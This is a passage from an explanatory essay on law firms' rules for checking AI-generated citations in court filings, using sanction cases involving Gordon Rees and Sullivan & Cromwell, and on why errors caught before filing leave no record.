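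In September, Gordon Rees adopted a new policy that requires lawyers to check every citation before filing a brief. Each lawyer must check the citations or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so, so the duty no longer depends on who used AI. The firm also trained its partners and paid more than $55,000 to cover the other side's legal fees. The court reprimanded the lawyer but found that the firm had taken reasonable steps. It ordered the firm to send the opinion and both policies to every lawyer and collect acknowledgments of receipt.

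Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm, had a stricter rule. Its manual told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026), and it tracked whether they had completed two required training modules. Yet in April 2026, the firm apologized to a bankruptcy judge for AI errors that opposing lawyers had found in an emergency motion. The firm admitted that its AI policies "were not followed", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's standard review also missed the errors.

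That admission leaves unclear which step failed. Whoever prepared the motion may have forgotten the rule, run out of time, or expected the reviewers to catch mistakes. The reviewers may have assumed that someone had already verified the citations.

Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a case that shows how errors can get through when two people share responsibility for a brief. Opposing lawyers found 14 places where the cited cases didn't support the brief's claims. The brief came from a firm of roughly 440 lawyers that required them to "meticulously review" AI output. The lead lawyer said he didn't consider reviewing the cited cases part of his final check. The lawyer who drafted the brief had already published a warning about using AI without verification, and another court had punished her for at least 12 invalid citations after she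 used ChatGPT. She clearly knew about the risk, so another guide explaining it would probably not have helped.

Even a lawyer who wants to follow a tool's capability statement may be unable to apply it without keeping track of which tool produced which passage. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a New York lawyer who admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers must personally review AI output, and who couldn't remember which AI tool he had used.

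### Prevented errors leave no record

These cases show that a verification rule isn't sufficient, even when a firm adds training and a second review. They don't show how often such rules work, because when a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, nobody outside the firm hears about it.

Suppose lawyers at one firm produce 1,000 drafts with invented citations and correct 995 of them before filing. Lawyers at another firm produce 10 such drafts and correct five. Both firms file five drafts with invented citations, although lawyers corrected 99.5% of the faulty drafts at the first firm and only half at the second.

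Counting failures across the profession has the same problem. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. More people may have used AI during that year, and more opposing parties may have looked for its mistakes. Many of the entries also involve people representing themselves, who had no employer's policy to follow.

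Rechecking old filings gives a better idea of how many errors got through. Gordon Rees checked the citations in all of its lawyer's earlier court filings and found only one other filing with suspected AI errors, which its managers already knew about. Its statement to the court also describes *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which lawyers at another firm broke a 2023 AI policy. That firm reviewed two years of those lawyers' federal filings in the region and found no more invented citations. But a clean filing may mean that the lawyers caught the AI's errors, or that they didn't use AI at all.

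A firm could collect the missing evidence by asking its citation checkers to record each error they remove before filing and whether it came from AI. Gordon Rees could do this without adding another check, because its new policy already requires someone to read every cited case.
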